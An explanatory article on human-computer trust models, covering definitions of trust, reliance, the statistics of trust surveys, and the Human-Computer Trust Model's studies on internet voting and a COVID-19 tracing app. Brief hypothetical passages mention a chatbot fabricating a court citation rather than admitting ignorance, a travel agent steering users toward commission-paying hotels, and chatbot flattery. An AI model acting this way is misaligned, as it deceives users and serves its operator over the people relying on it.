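# Human-computer trust models and their use in designing AI systems

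## What trust in a computer is, and what a trust model does

A human-computer trust model is a theory of what people's trust in computer systems consists of, what raises or lowers it, and how to measure it. Over about three decades, psychologists, engineers and information-systems researchers have built many such models, first for autopilots and factory controllers and later for online shops, robots and chatbots. Researchers use the models to write questionnaires, and designers use them to decide what a system should do and show so that people trust it to a sensible degree.

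Accidents are much of the reason researchers study people's trust in automation. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automatic systems, opens with examples of people trusting automation too much or too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty left a malfunctioning navigation system in charge for 24 hours, and the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Relying on automation that is not up to the job is usually called misuse, and rejecting automation that is up to the job is called disuse.

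### Two definitions

Trust is hard to study scientifically because researchers use the word to mean different things. McKnight and Chervany compared sixty books and articles in *The Meanings of Trust* (1996) and found that some scholars used it for a personality trait, some for a belief about a particular person, and others for a feature of institutions, such as the assurance that banking regulations provide. Thirty-six of the sixty works used it in more than one of these ways. Definitions still varied when Razin and Feigh reviewed questionnaires about trust in automation in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (2023). They list authors who treat trust as an attitude, a belief, an expectation, a judgement, a willingness, a confidence, or reliance itself.

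Most current models start from one of two definitions of trust. One comes from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people who work together. It defines trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, and is willing to depend on this even without any means of checking or controlling what the other does. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. The willingness itself carries no risk. A manager may be willing to give a subordinate an important account, but takes a risk only by handing it over.

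Mayer and colleagues also limit trust to cases where the truster sees the other party as acting "with volition". They argue that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. Their definition leaves open whether a computer is more like a colleague or the weather, and philosophers still dispute this.

Lee and See, writing about machines, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a piece of automation. Drawing on social psychology, they argue that beliefs about a system give rise to trust, which is an attitude towards the system. That attitude leads to an intention to use the system, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

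The two definitions are one step apart in that chain. Lee and See class willingness as an intention, and they warn that anyone who defines trust as an intention or a behaviour may mistake the effects of workload or self-confidence for effects of trust. Their warning applies most strongly to definitions that equate trust with use. But a researcher who defines trust as willingness has to ask what the person would put at stake, which is an advantage. A user can think well of a medical chatbot and still be unwilling to change a dose on its advice. The word "trust" on its own is best kept for the willingness, though studies that follow Lee and See often measure the opinion.

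### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Four other notions lie close to trust, and much confusion in the field comes from letting one stand in for another.

| Term | Meaning | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A person's willingness to be vulnerable to a system's actions, given what the person expects it to do | Ask what the person would be willing to leave to it |
| Trustworthiness | The properties of the system, and of those who run it, that make trust in it justified | Test the system and examine its operators |
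| Perceived trustworthiness | What a person believes about those properties, rightly or wrongly | Ask the person about the system |
| Reliance | Acting on the system's output or leaving a task to it, with or without trust | Watch what the person does |
| Propensity to trust | A general tendency to trust, before knowing the particular system | Ask before the person meets the system |

A radiologist may think that her hospital's image-reading software misses small tumours but still rely on it heavily, because the hospital requires her to use it and she has no time to repeat its work. Her trust in the software is low, but a log of her clicks would make it look high. Mayer and colleagues described the same pattern among employees, who may cooperate with people they do not trust because a control system or a lack of alternatives leaves them little choice.

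A driver who follows a navigation app with an out-of-date map may think the app is accurate and be willing to depend on it. The app's perceived trustworthiness and the driver's trust are then both high, but its actual trustworthiness is low. No questionnaire the driver fills in will reveal the fault, because the fault is in the map. A translator fluent in six languages may think well of a good translation program and be willing to depend on it, yet not open it for years. The translator's trust is real and justified, but there is no reliance to observe. Lee and See mention a similar case in the workplace, where operators trust the automation and intend to use it but do not have enough time to engage it.

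These separations also occur in real cases. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but consulted them less often, for fear of looking incompetent. One called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because it was the only help available at two in the morning. Eight interviews can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is, and the evidence of reliance comes from the students' own descriptions rather than from observation. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychology by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), describes stronger evidence from a cross-cultural study. Participants said they trusted AI moral advisers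 less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much after advice from either.

Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance may be separate, with beliefs about accuracy driving trust and social comfort driving reliance. Mayer and colleagues' older model offers a less drastic explanation, in which a person compares trust with the risk of the situation and acts if the trust is greater. One student explained that AI makes mistakes "but I can check it privately without anyone judging me". Checking privately lowers the risk, so a little trust is enough. Asking a teaching assistant puts the student's standing at risk, so even high trust in the assistant's knowledge may not be enough. In this explanation trust still affects behaviour, but predicting behaviour from a trust score also requires knowing the stakes and the alternatives. The explanation does not cover the radiologist,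 who acts because she has to.

Trust is also specific to particular tasks. Mayer and colleagues argue that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?", and *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) makes the same point about programming tools: a person may trust an assistant with one job and distrust it with another. Reliance is even more specific. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe trust as a broad impression of a system, whereas reliance appears case by case, each time someone accepts or rejects a piece of advice. The kind of task matters more now that AI systems send emails and change files for their users. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using such an agent, notes that most trust research concerns systems that recommend or inform. When a system acts, the user has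 to judge both whether the result is correct and whether the system should have acted at all.

Propensity to trust is a characteristic of the person, present before they know anything about the system. Questionnaires measure it with general statements, such as that most people keep their promises. Mayer and colleagues expect it to matter most at the start, when the person has no other information. Propensity to trust people is only loosely related to propensity to trust machines. Everett and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.45 in England, and weaker ones in Germany and Singapore. The term's meaning varies between papers. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026), a paper on matching trust to technology, uses "trust propensity" for the willingness to accept vulnerability, which is how Mayer and colleagues define trust itself.

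### What a model contains

Trust and perceived competence are constructs, meaning qualities that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from people's answers to several questions. To measure perceived competence, a questionnaire might ask how strongly a person agrees with the statement "The system is capable of interpreting situations correctly" and with two or three similar statements. If people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, researchers treat the answers as signs of a single underlying belief.

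A model then joins its constructs with arrows. An arrow from perceived competence to trust is a claim that believing a system competent makes people more willing to depend on it. In a full diagram there are therefore two sorts of arrow, from each construct to the answers that indicate it, and from construct to construct. Written as equations, with the scores on a common scale, a small model looks like this:

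answer = *loading* × construct + error

trust = *b*₁ × perceived competence + *b*₂ × perceived benevolence + remainder

Perceived benevolence is the belief that the system acts in the user's interest. The loading shows how strongly an answer is related to the construct it measures. The remainder represents every influence on trust that the model omits.

Researchers usually use structural equation modelling to put numbers on the arrows. The software takes a table of answers, with one row for each person and one column for each question, and calculates how strongly the answers to each pair of questions vary together. In the classic version, it then adjusts the loadings and *b*₁ and *b*₂ until the relationships the model implies match those in the data as closely as possible. In a common variant, partial least squares, the software combines the answers for each construct into a weighted score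 and runs ordinary regressions between the scores.

The numbers *b*₁ and *b*₂ are path coefficients. Suppose *b*₁, the coefficient for perceived competence, is 0.5, and two people rate the system's benevolence the same but differ by one standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) in perceived competence. Their predicted trust then differs by half a standard deviation. A coefficient near zero means that the belief adds little to the prediction once the other beliefs are included, and a negative one means that trust falls as the belief gets stronger, as one might expect with perceived risk.

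R² is the share of the differences in trust between respondents that the predictors together account for. If *b*₁ is 0.5, *b*₂ is 0.3, and the two beliefs correlate at 0.4, then R² is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.12, or 0.46. The remainder accounts for the other 54 per cent. A high R² can make a model look better than it is. It describes the people who have already answered, and the model may do worse with the next group. It also rises if the trust questions nearly repeat the competence questions, and Everett and colleagues note that many trust scales ask about both.

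A path coefficient of 0.5 from one survey cannot show that raising perceived competence by one unit would raise trust by half a unit. In the simplest case, with one belief and trust, the path coefficient equals the correlation between them, which is the same in both directions. If perceived competence and trust correlate at 0.5, an arrow from competence to trust gets a coefficient of 0.5, and so does an arrow from trust to competence. Both models fit the data equally well, but in the second, people rate a system as more competent because they already trust it. The same correlation can also arise with no arrow between the two, if a trusting disposition raises both ratings.

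Bollen and Pearl (2012), in *Eight Myths About Causality and Structural Equation Models*, defend the method but acknowledge this limit plainly. The analysis uses causal assumptions as well as data, and the coefficients are causal only if those assumptions are true. The strongest assumptions are the missing arrows, because leaving one out amounts to claiming that an influence is exactly zero. Data can count against these assumptions if the model fits badly. A good fit makes them more believable but doesn't prove them, since a rival diagram may fit as well. In that case, Bollen and Pearl recommend comparing the rivals under experimental conditions.

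*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) illustrates this difficulty. Its model has an arrow from trust to the use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for emotional support. The data come from active users at a single point in time. Trust may well have led these people to use the chatbot, but months of comforting conversations could also have built the trust. Mayer and colleagues' model includes such a loop, in which good outcomes improve a person's view of the party that produced them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure trust before use begins, or change the system for a random half of the users and compare the two groups.

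### Three kinds of model

People use "trust model" for theories with quite different purposes. Some are lists of beliefs, the best known being Mayer and colleagues' ability, benevolence and integrity. Researchers use such a list to decide what to ask about. It fails if it omits a belief that matters, or if respondents cannot tell two of its entries apart.

Other models describe how trust changes. In Lee and See's model, trust guides how much a person relies on automation, and relying on it gives the person new information that alters their trust. Testing such a model requires measurements over time, so a single survey can hardly test it. Still other models are equations that predict trust, or predict use from trust, with coefficients estimated from data. These are the easiest to check, because researchers can see whether a coefficient reappears in a new sample, but also the easiest to overinterpret,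 for the reasons just given. One publication may contain more than one kind of model. Mayer and colleagues offer a list, a feedback loop and a rule for when trust leads to action, but no coefficients.

The term "human-computer trust" does not identify which model a study has used. Everett and colleagues list two separate instruments under that name in their table of trust scales. One is the 12-question Human-Computer Trust Scale, which grew out of the Human-Computer Trust Model that Sousa, Lamas and Dias began in 2014. The other is a 25-question scale that Madsen and Gregor published in 2000. The two scales divide trust into different constructs, so a "human-computer trust score" is hard to interpret without knowing which questionnaire produced it.

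## What people must believe about a machine to trust it

In most models of trust in machines, people trust a machine because of a few beliefs about it. These are usually that the machine can do the job, that it does the job in a way the person accepts, and that it or its maker is on the person's side. Together these beliefs make up perceived trustworthiness. Researchers first listed such beliefs to describe trust between people, and they still disagree about whether or how each one applies to machines.

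### Lists borrowed from couples and colleagues

In 1987 Bonnie Muir, who studied how people use computer decision aids, proposed one of the first lists of what people must believe about a machine to trust it. She borrowed the list from research on couples. In 1985 the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had argued that the basis of trust between partners changes as the relationship matures. In Lee and See's summary, trust rests first on predictability, or how well one can anticipate what the other will do, then on dependability, or how consistent the other person is, and finally on faith, a general judgement that one can rely on them.

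With a machine, the sequence might begin when a dairy operator notices that an automatic controller opens the steam valve whenever the milk cools. After some weeks, she regards the controller as dependable. She relies on faith when she leaves it in charge during a fault she has never seen it handle.

Lee and See point to a similar progression in Shoshana Zuboff's study of workers adapting to new technology. The workers' trust depended first on trial and error, then on understanding how the technology worked, and then on faith. The parallel is loose because workers can learn how a machine operates from a manual, while partners have to infer each other's character from behaviour. Predictability alone is also a weak basis for trust, since a controller that scorches every batch is predictable.

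Mayer and colleagues start instead from ability, the set of skills that lets someone get results in a particular area. Benevolence is how much the trusted party wants to do good to the truster, apart from any selfish motive. Integrity is the truster's perception that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable, so someone who faithfully follows bad principles lacks it. A financial adviser can have one of these qualities without the others. A brilliant adviser may cheat, an honest one may be incompetent, and one who is both honest and competent may give little thought to a small client's affairs.

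The rest of the model explains how these beliefs lead to action. Suppose the owner of a small firm is deciding whether to let an accounting program pay invoices without her approval. She starts with her general propensity to trust, and her beliefs about the program's ability, integrity and benevolence raise or lower her trust in it. She weighs that trust against the perceived risk, which in this model means what she could gain or lose, regardless of her opinion of the program. If the invoices are small and the bank can reverse payments, modest trust is enough for her to switch the feature on. A month of correct payments would then improve her view of the program's ability, while a payment to a fraudster would damage it.

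Mayer and colleagues also expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, before the truster has seen much evidence of benevolence, and benevolence to matter more as the relationship develops.

The model has decent support as an account of trust between people. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, studied employees' trust in top management for fourteen months, including a nine-month quasi-experiment (a comparison without full random assignment). A more acceptable appraisal system increased employees' trust in management. Their beliefs about managers' ability, benevolence and integrity mediated the link between their opinion of the system and their trust. A better opinion of the system went with better opinions of the managers, which in turn went with more trust.

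McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, review later work on the model. They cite a meta-analysis, which pools many studies, in which propensity to trust and beliefs about trustworthiness each had a separate effect. They also cite research that adds two more beliefs, predictability and transparency, and a study that found each belief's weight varied with how much people depended on one another. Using three beliefs is convenient, but this evidence doesn't show that a model must have exactly three.

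### Translating the list for machines

Lee and See replace ability, integrity and benevolence with performance, process and purpose, terms from Lee and Moray's earlier work on automatic plants. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliably it achieves the operator's goals. Process is how the automation works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why someone built it, and whether people are using it as the designer intended. McGrath and colleagues explain that benevolence requires intentions, which automation lacks, so purpose refers to the designer's intentions instead.

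The replacement is not exact, because purpose covers both whether a system is used as its designer intended and whether it is meant to serve the user's interests, and one can be true without the other. A driver who uses a motorway steering system on city streets is outside the designer's intent, though nobody wishes the driver harm. Someone who scrolls through a video app until three in the morning may be using it as its designers hoped, even though the app is not designed for that person's good.

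In Lee and See's account, people also use each kind of information to infer the others. An operator who sees good performance may conclude that the process is sound, and one who knows the designer's intent can guess how the system works. Trust based on several kinds of information is therefore more robust than trust based on one. When a lane-keeping system fails, a driver who knows only that it has worked so far has no other reason to trust it, but one who knows that it follows painted lines can attribute the failure to worn paint and keep trusting the system where the paint is fresh.

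Information-systems researchers translated the list differently, into functionality, reliability and helpfulness. In *Do People Trust Facebook as a Technology or as a "Person"?*, Lankton and McKnight (2008) define functionality as having the features a task needs. Reliability means that the technology will keep operating properly and consistently, and helpfulness means that it will provide adequate and responsive help, usually through a help function. They deliberately avoid treating software as a person in these definitions. Software cannot care about its users, but it can still help them when they are stuck, for instance through a help page.

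McKnight and colleagues made these three beliefs part of a larger model in 2011. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarises the model's three layers as a general propensity to trust technology, then the assurances that institutions provide, and finally trust in a specific technology.

The lists match up roughly as follows.

| List | Can it do the job? | Does it work acceptably? | Is it on my side? | Where the match breaks |
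|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muir, from research on couples | Predictability | Dependability | Faith | Bad behaviour can be predictable, and faith is broader than a belief in goodwill |
| Mayer and colleagues | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence | Integrity and benevolence presuppose principles and intentions |
| Lee and See | Performance, including reliability | Process | Purpose | Purpose is about the designer, and partly about whether the use is the intended one |
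| McKnight and colleagues | Functionality | Reliability | Helpfulness | Reliability is in a different column from Lee and See's, and a help function is not goodwill |

Reliability is the term most likely to mislead. Lee and See count it as part of performance, while Lankton and McKnight treat it as the counterpart of integrity, because a technology that works every time keeps an implicit promise. But a loan-screening program that rejects every applicant from one postcode is consistent, and few of those applicants would say it has integrity. Two studies that both report an effect of "reliability" may therefore be about different beliefs. Helpfulness has a similar weakness, since a fraudulent online shop could have an excellent help page.

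### Facebook and Microsoft Access

In *Degrees of Humanness in Technology*, Tripp, McKnight and Lankton (2011) proposed that researchers choose between the two sets of beliefs based on how human the technology seems. They classed Facebook as high in humanness, a recommendation agent (software that suggests products) as medium, and the database program Microsoft Access as low.

In *Technology, Humanness, and Trust*, Lankton, McKnight and Tripp (2015) measured human-like beliefs (ability, integrity and benevolence) and system-like beliefs (functionality, reliability and helpfulness) about Facebook and Access. The beliefs that matched the technology had stronger effects on selected outcomes, with human-like beliefs having more influence for Facebook and system-like beliefs for Access. In a second study, they examined what makes one technology seem more human than the other. The two programs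 differed in social presence, the sense of being in contact with someone, and in the social activities they make possible.

The result is plausible, but it comes from only two products, Facebook and Access, which differ in more than how human they seem. People mostly use Facebook for pleasure and Access for work or study. Much of Facebook's apparent humanness also comes from the other people on it. Either difference could change which beliefs matter for trust.

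Earlier findings about Facebook alone are less clear-cut. Lankton and McKnight (2009), in *Predicting Facebook Continuance Intention*, found that human-like and system-like beliefs had similar effects on whether college-aged users were willing to depend on the site. Their 2008 survey of 362 students who used Facebook gave a similar result. Intention to keep using the site correlated most strongly with beliefs about its functionality (0.39) and competence, the survey's word for ability (0.36). The correlations for integrity, benevolence, reliability and helpfulness were between 0.17 and 0.24. In that survey, whether the statements were about getting the job done mattered more than whether their wording suggested a person or a tool.

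### A chatbot, a fraud detector and an agent

The human-like list seems an obvious fit for chatbots. The 2026 paper *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* argues that people trust industrial automation because of properties they can observe, such as consistent performance, whereas chatbots work in areas where people are used to human advice. Users may then mistake a knowledgeable tone for correctness, or think better of the rest of the system because it writes fluently.

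But seeming human does not reliably make people trust a chatbot more. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a study of university students, found that ratings of human-likeness added almost nothing to the prediction of overall trust once six other ratings were included (the coefficient was −0.01). In *CompanionSim* (2026), an experiment with simulated chatbots, 628 people in the United States found chatbots less likable when they behaved like companions, and had less cognitive trust in them (trust based more on judgement than on feeling). Claiming to have a relationship with the user was among the behaviours that lowered ratings most consistently.

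These results count against making a chatbot act like a friend, but it is still worth asking whether users think it is honest, since someone can find a chatbot unlike a human and still suspect it of flattery. The students' trust in ChatGPT depended on ethical attributes as well as functional ones. *Trust in AI and its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (2022) likewise found that human-like trust and trust in functionality were both related to people's intention to use AI, though functionality had the larger total effect. A sensible questionnaire for a chatbot would cover functionality and integrity, and would include warmth only if the product is meant for companionship.

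The system-like list suits a bank's fraud detector fairly well. The detector doesn't converse with anyone. It scores payments and passes the suspicious ones to an analyst, who needs to know whether it has the functions the work requires and whether it runs consistently. But a detector that lets almost no fraud through will usually block many honest customers too, and the analyst may think this is a bad tradeoff even if the software works exactly as specified. The list doesn't cover this objection, which fits under Lee and See's notion of process but not under consistency. A customer whose card stops working abroad will probably wonder more about the bank's motives than about the software.

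Users must believe more things about an agent that books travel or answers email for them than about other systems before they trust it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reviews studies, most of them in controlled settings, in which people's relationships with more autonomous and human-like systems resembled their relationships with humans, and people tended to trust those systems. Reliability, in the sense of doing the same thing every time, is a poor standard for an agent that handles a user's travel or email. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that agents with memory change their behaviour over time in response to the user. An agent that handles the same request differently in March and in June may be working as it should.

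The agent's user also has to believe that it will make trade-offs as she would, such as between a cheap flight and a tolerable departure time, and that it is not steering her towards hotels that pay its operator a commission. These beliefs are close to beliefs in its integrity and benevolence. A program could have every function she needs, work without a fault and offer excellent help, and still not meet either expectation.

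### Can users tell the beliefs apart?

A longer list of beliefs is useful only if people can tell the beliefs apart. Researchers test this with factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people answer alike. If statements about integrity and statements about ability form separate groups, respondents seem to hold two beliefs. If all the answers rise and fall together, the questionnaire has measured one general impression, even though it lists several beliefs.

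In their 2008 survey, Lankton and McKnight compared seven models of how students' answers about Facebook group together. The model with a single overall factor fitted very badly, and the one with six separate beliefs fitted best. Competence and integrity correlated at only 0.39, so many students who thought Facebook competent did not think it equally honest. Integrity and benevolence correlated much more strongly, at 0.69.

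The survey also provides a check on the proposed pairs of human-like and system-like beliefs. A structure that grouped each system-like belief with its human-like counterpart fitted the data almost as well as one that kept all six beliefs separate. But judging by the individual correlations, only the pairing of functionality with competence (0.65) looks secure. Reliability correlated slightly more strongly with functionality (0.53) than with integrity (0.51), its proposed counterpart, and helpfulness correlated as strongly with functionality as with its own proposed counterpart, benevolence (both 0.41).

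The questionnaire's layout may have exaggerated the differences between beliefs. It grouped the statements into blocks, each under a line naming the belief, such as one saying that the site "has Integrity". Respondents who read those lines could see which answers were supposed to go together.

Sun and colleagues studied trust in generative AI. They surveyed 1,546 people in China and the United States using 72 statements, cut the list to 22, and checked the result on another 1,426 people. Benevolence and integrity merged into one factor, while competence stayed separate but correlated with the merged factor at 0.66. That is well above the 0.39 correlation between competence and integrity for Facebook, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the technology may not be the reason. If a chatbot's fluent prose influences every other judgement people make about it, we would expect a high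 correlation.

The label "benevolence and integrity" is also broader than the statements under it. Most of the five are about confiding in the AI, such as whether it would keep a secret or think one's worries silly. Statements about honesty grouped elsewhere, with "I can trust the information presented to me by AI" under competence and "The AI is deceptive" under perceived risk. The latter grouping may be partly due to wording, since all five risk statements are negative and people often answer negative statements alike whatever their subject. Even so, these respondents did not treat an AI's honesty as a single trait that belonged with its goodwill.

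Users can give an AI different ratings for integrity and ability, at least when a questionnaire invites them to, but it is less clear that they have the evidence to judge the two separately. Suppose a chatbot cites a court case that does not exist. If a junior lawyer did this, a senior colleague would ask whether the lawyer had been careless or had lied, and could look for a motive. The chatbot's user sees only the false citation. The chatbot may lack knowledge, which is a matter of ability, or its design may favour giving some answer over admitting ignorance, which is closer to a matter of integrity. The user cannot tell which explanation is right from a single exchange. A user who gives the chatbot a low rating for integrity may therefore be doing little more than complaining about the mistake in moral terms.

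### The case for dropping benevolence

*Mortal vs. Machine* (2025), an article about trust in robots, proposes a shorter list so that people can rate a human and a robot, such as a forklift driver and an autonomous forklift, on the same ten statements. Five statements are about ability, which here includes reliability. The other five are about value congruence, which replaces integrity, and none are about benevolence.

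Value congruence is how closely the other party seems to weigh evidence, constraints and objectives as the truster would. It has three parts: how much weight each criterion gets, such as speed against safety; which constraints are absolute and which are negotiable; and when it is acceptable to sacrifice one aim for another. In the article's example, nurses on a children's ward overrode a robot that dispensed drugs. The robot made no medication errors, but its route planning put speed ahead of quiet, and it kept waking the children.

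Value congruence suits machines better than integrity does. A robot does not make promises or feel shame, but its software contains priorities, which engineers can often inspect and change. Value congruence also lets the bank's analyst explain what is wrong with a fraud detector that works as specified but blocks too many honest customers.

The article argues that benevolence should be dropped because current robots cannot have genuine goodwill and people struggle to answer questions about it. In two experiments it cites, respondents marked nearly half of the benevolence-type statements as not applicable to robots. The article accepts that polite or sympathetic behaviour makes robots seem warmer and people more likely to comply with them, but attributes this to what users infer about the designers and organisations behind the robots.

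The evidence from the two experiments fits the proposal poorly, because the sample statement quoted in the article, "This robot is principled", sounds more like integrity than benevolence. The finding therefore counts against moral language in general, not goodwill in particular. The proposal also depends heavily on the wish to compare humans with robots. A scale with identical statements for both has to omit any belief that makes sense only for people, whether or not that belief affects trust. This justifies leaving benevolence out of a comparison between a forklift driver and a forklift, but gives little reason to leave it out of a model of why people trust a software travel agent. The article allows researchers to add questions about benevolence where the setting calls for them.

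The statements for value congruence also need revision. Only two of the five mention priorities. The others are about whether the human or robot applies consistent rules, follows agreed procedures and is fair to others, although the article distinguishes value congruence from fairness. Applying consistent rules is close to what Lankton and McKnight call reliability, which *Mortal vs. Machine* places under ability. The article reports no new data, so it is unknown whether the five statements measure the same thing, or whether respondents would separate them from ability.

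Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could have goodwill, but a questionnaire can avoid that question by using statements about the people in charge of the machine. For example, users can understand and dispute the statement "The company that runs this agent puts my interests ahead of its own", which attributes no feelings to software. The Human-Computer Trust Model of Sousa, Gulati and their colleagues instead includes benevolence as a belief about the system itself, alongside competence and perceived risk.

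## The Human-Computer Trust Model and its tests

The Human-Computer Trust Model (HCTM) is a theory of which beliefs lead people to trust a computer system or stop them from trusting it. It currently has four: that the system is competent, that it acts in the user's interest, that using it is risky, and that laws and safeguards protect the user. Researchers at Tallinn University in Estonia, with colleagues elsewhere, have revised the list several times since 2014, often because some of the beliefs did not predict trust in a survey.

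### Seven qualities from life online

In *A Model for Human-Computer Trust*, Sousa, Lamas and Dias (2014) proposed seven qualities that support trust: motivation, willingness, competence, benevolence, predictability, honesty and reciprocity. They drew the list from a literature review and from design sessions with experts and users. They also borrowed from technology acceptance models, which use beliefs, such as how useful a system seems, to predict whether people will adopt it. In their model, the seven qualities help people form beliefs about a person or system, and those beliefs make people readier to share, communicate and form relationships online. They hoped that software would one day monitor trust in real time and prompt designers or managers to moderate, improve or restore it.

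Their early evidence was mostly about trust between people who were using computers. In the largest study, they analysed 340 survey responses from Portuguese teachers and students about their trust in others, their expectations of give and take, and their readiness for online relationships.

Another study followed small groups of students on a course run by universities in Finland, Norway, Romania and Estonia. Reciprocity, kindness and benevolence helped to hold the groups together, while predictability and competence mattered when the students chose their software. Some of the seven qualities seemed to be about fellow students and others about tools, so a model of trust in machines might not need them all.

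### The internet-voting test

Siddharth Gulati, a doctoral student at Tallinn University, tested the seven qualities with Sousa and Lamas in a survey about Estonia's internet voting service. They collected 227 responses between April 2016 and January 2017, and analysed the 207 from people who had voted online. They dropped 20 statements based on how strongly each was related to its construct, and kept 22 that covered all seven qualities and trust itself.

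| Quality | Meaning in the voting survey | Did it predict trust? | Share predictable from the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | The service is easy to use and works accurately | Yes | 75% |
| Honesty | The service is sincere and keeps its promises | Yes | 66% |
| Benevolence | The service acts in the user's interest, and its other users share the user's values | Yes | 64% |
| Predictability | The user can forecast what the service will do | No | 63% |
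| Motivation | The user feels able to carry out tasks with technology | No | 61% |
| Reciprocity | The user feels part of a group whose members give and take | No | 45% |
| Willingness | The user expects more good than harm from using the service | No | 30% |

The seven factors together accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in trust (R² = 0.768), but only competence, benevolence and honesty had statistically significant effects.

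The failure of reciprocity is the easiest to explain. Its statements came from research on why people share knowledge in online networks, where a member who answers a question today may need an answer tomorrow. A voter has no such relationship with a voting service. The researchers similarly noted that the 2014 model was meant for people interacting through technology.

They attributed the other three failures to the setting. They argued that Estonians are so used to online public services that their confidence with technology, expectations of benefit and ability to predict the service have little to do with whether they trust it. Nearly 95 per cent of Estonians are used to declaring their taxes online.

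This explanation is plausible for motivation. If almost everyone feels able to use the service, that feeling cannot distinguish those who trust it from those who don't. But that would produce a coefficient near zero, and the researchers were explaining a negative one. The explanation is even weaker for predictability, because people who have used a service for years have had time to learn how it behaves and might well base their trust on that. The researchers had also chosen to study internet voting partly because trust in it was low despite the country's enthusiasm for technology, so being used to online services had evidently not been enough to make people trust it.

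Other explanations have more to do with the survey than with Estonia. One is that the beliefs overlap. A voter who thinks the service is competent will usually find it predictable too, and the analysis measures only what predictability adds to the other six qualities. The last column of the table, calculated from the study's figures, shows how much of each quality could be predicted from the other six. Competence overlapped most and still predicted trust, so overlap cannot be the whole explanation. But predictability may matter to voters even though it added nothing to this equation.

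Another is the choice of respondents, because the analysis left out people who had never voted online, probably including many of those who trusted the service least. When a sample contains few distrustful people, any belief that separates them from trustful people will seem less closely related to trust than it is.

The model treats willingness as a cause of trust, but Mayer and colleagues, whose definition the researchers cite, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. The model therefore risks explaining trust in terms of itself. The survey avoided this by giving "willingness" another meaning. One of the retained statements was about whether internet voting would make the respondent more efficient, which is a matter of convenience.

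The researchers also acknowledged that they had not accounted for voters' trust in the government. Romanov, Duenas Cid and Leets later examined trust in the technology and in institutions together, also in Estonia, in *State versus Technology*. Kozminski University's *What drives internet voting*, a summary of such research, attributes the success of Estonian internet voting partly to trust in public institutions, as well as to good engineering. A voter who calls the service honest may therefore be thinking of the officials who run it. If so, the effects of honesty and benevolence in the 2017 test are partly effects of trust in the state, and a private company could not assume that identical software would produce the same effects.

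### Siri and products that do not exist

Gulati's next study, in 2018, was about Siri, Apple's voice assistant. According to Tallinn University's *Doctoral thesis introduces a scale to measure human's trust in technology*, it reduced the seven factors to four. He then used design fiction, a method in which people read or watch a story about a fictional but plausible device. After he used two such scenarios, three factors remained: competence, benevolence and perceived risk. The team used these to build the first Human-Computer Trust Scale (HCTS), which had 12 statements. *Design, development and evaluation of a human-computer trust scale* (Gulati, Sousa and Lamas, 2019) reported two studies of its reliability and validity, with 118 and 183 people.

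Design fiction lets a team study trust before it has built anything, without bad experiences of an earlier version affecting people's answers. But respondents have no performance to judge. When someone rates an imaginary delivery drone as competent, the rating reflects the story and what the person already thinks about drones. A team can reasonably use such ratings to choose between early concepts, but they provide little evidence of how people will rate the finished drone after it botches a delivery.

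Perceived risk was not among the original seven qualities. Beltrão, Sousa and Lamas (2025), in *Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale*, write that it combines willingness and honesty. Sousa and Kalju (2022), in *Modeling Trust in COVID-19 Contact-Tracing Apps Using the Human-Computer Trust Scale*, instead trace it to willingness and motivation.

The difference matters because honesty predicted trust in the voting study and motivation did not. If honesty went into perceived risk, little of it remains, since none of the statements in the current scale is about whether the system tells the truth. This omission may matter little for a voting service or a robot arm, but it is serious for a chatbot, because a user can think a chatbot capable, helpful and fairly safe and still suspect it of making things up.

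### A tracing app

In April 2021 Sousa and Kalju studied HOIA, an Estonian app that warned people if they had been close to someone with COVID-19. Only 4.7 per cent of the population used the app for this purpose in 2021, and the researchers wanted to know why people did not trust it. They used an adapted version of the scale and put reciprocity back into the model. They recruited respondents mainly through Facebook and other social networks, showed them the official video about HOIA, and analysed 78 questionnaires.

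Competence had the largest coefficient (0.50), followed by perceived risk (−0.29) and reciprocity (0.20). The coefficient for benevolence was 0.06 and not statistically significant, so only two of the three beliefs in the 2019 scale predicted trust here.

People may still have cared whose interests the app served. Benevolence correlated strongly with trust (0.73), but it also correlated with competence (0.75), so it added almost nothing to the prediction of trust once the model included competence. The estimate is also imprecise because the study had only 78 participants, and the data are compatible with a true coefficient of 0.2 for benevolence.

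Reciprocity succeeded in the HOIA study after failing in the voting study, but the two surveys asked about different things under that name. One HOIA statement was about expecting "a knowledgeable and meaningful response" after sharing something with the app. This concerns what the app gives back, which is close to competence. Sousa and Kalju nevertheless kept the old definition, in which people with high reciprocity see themselves as part of a group. The two results therefore don't show that reciprocity matters for health apps but not for voting.

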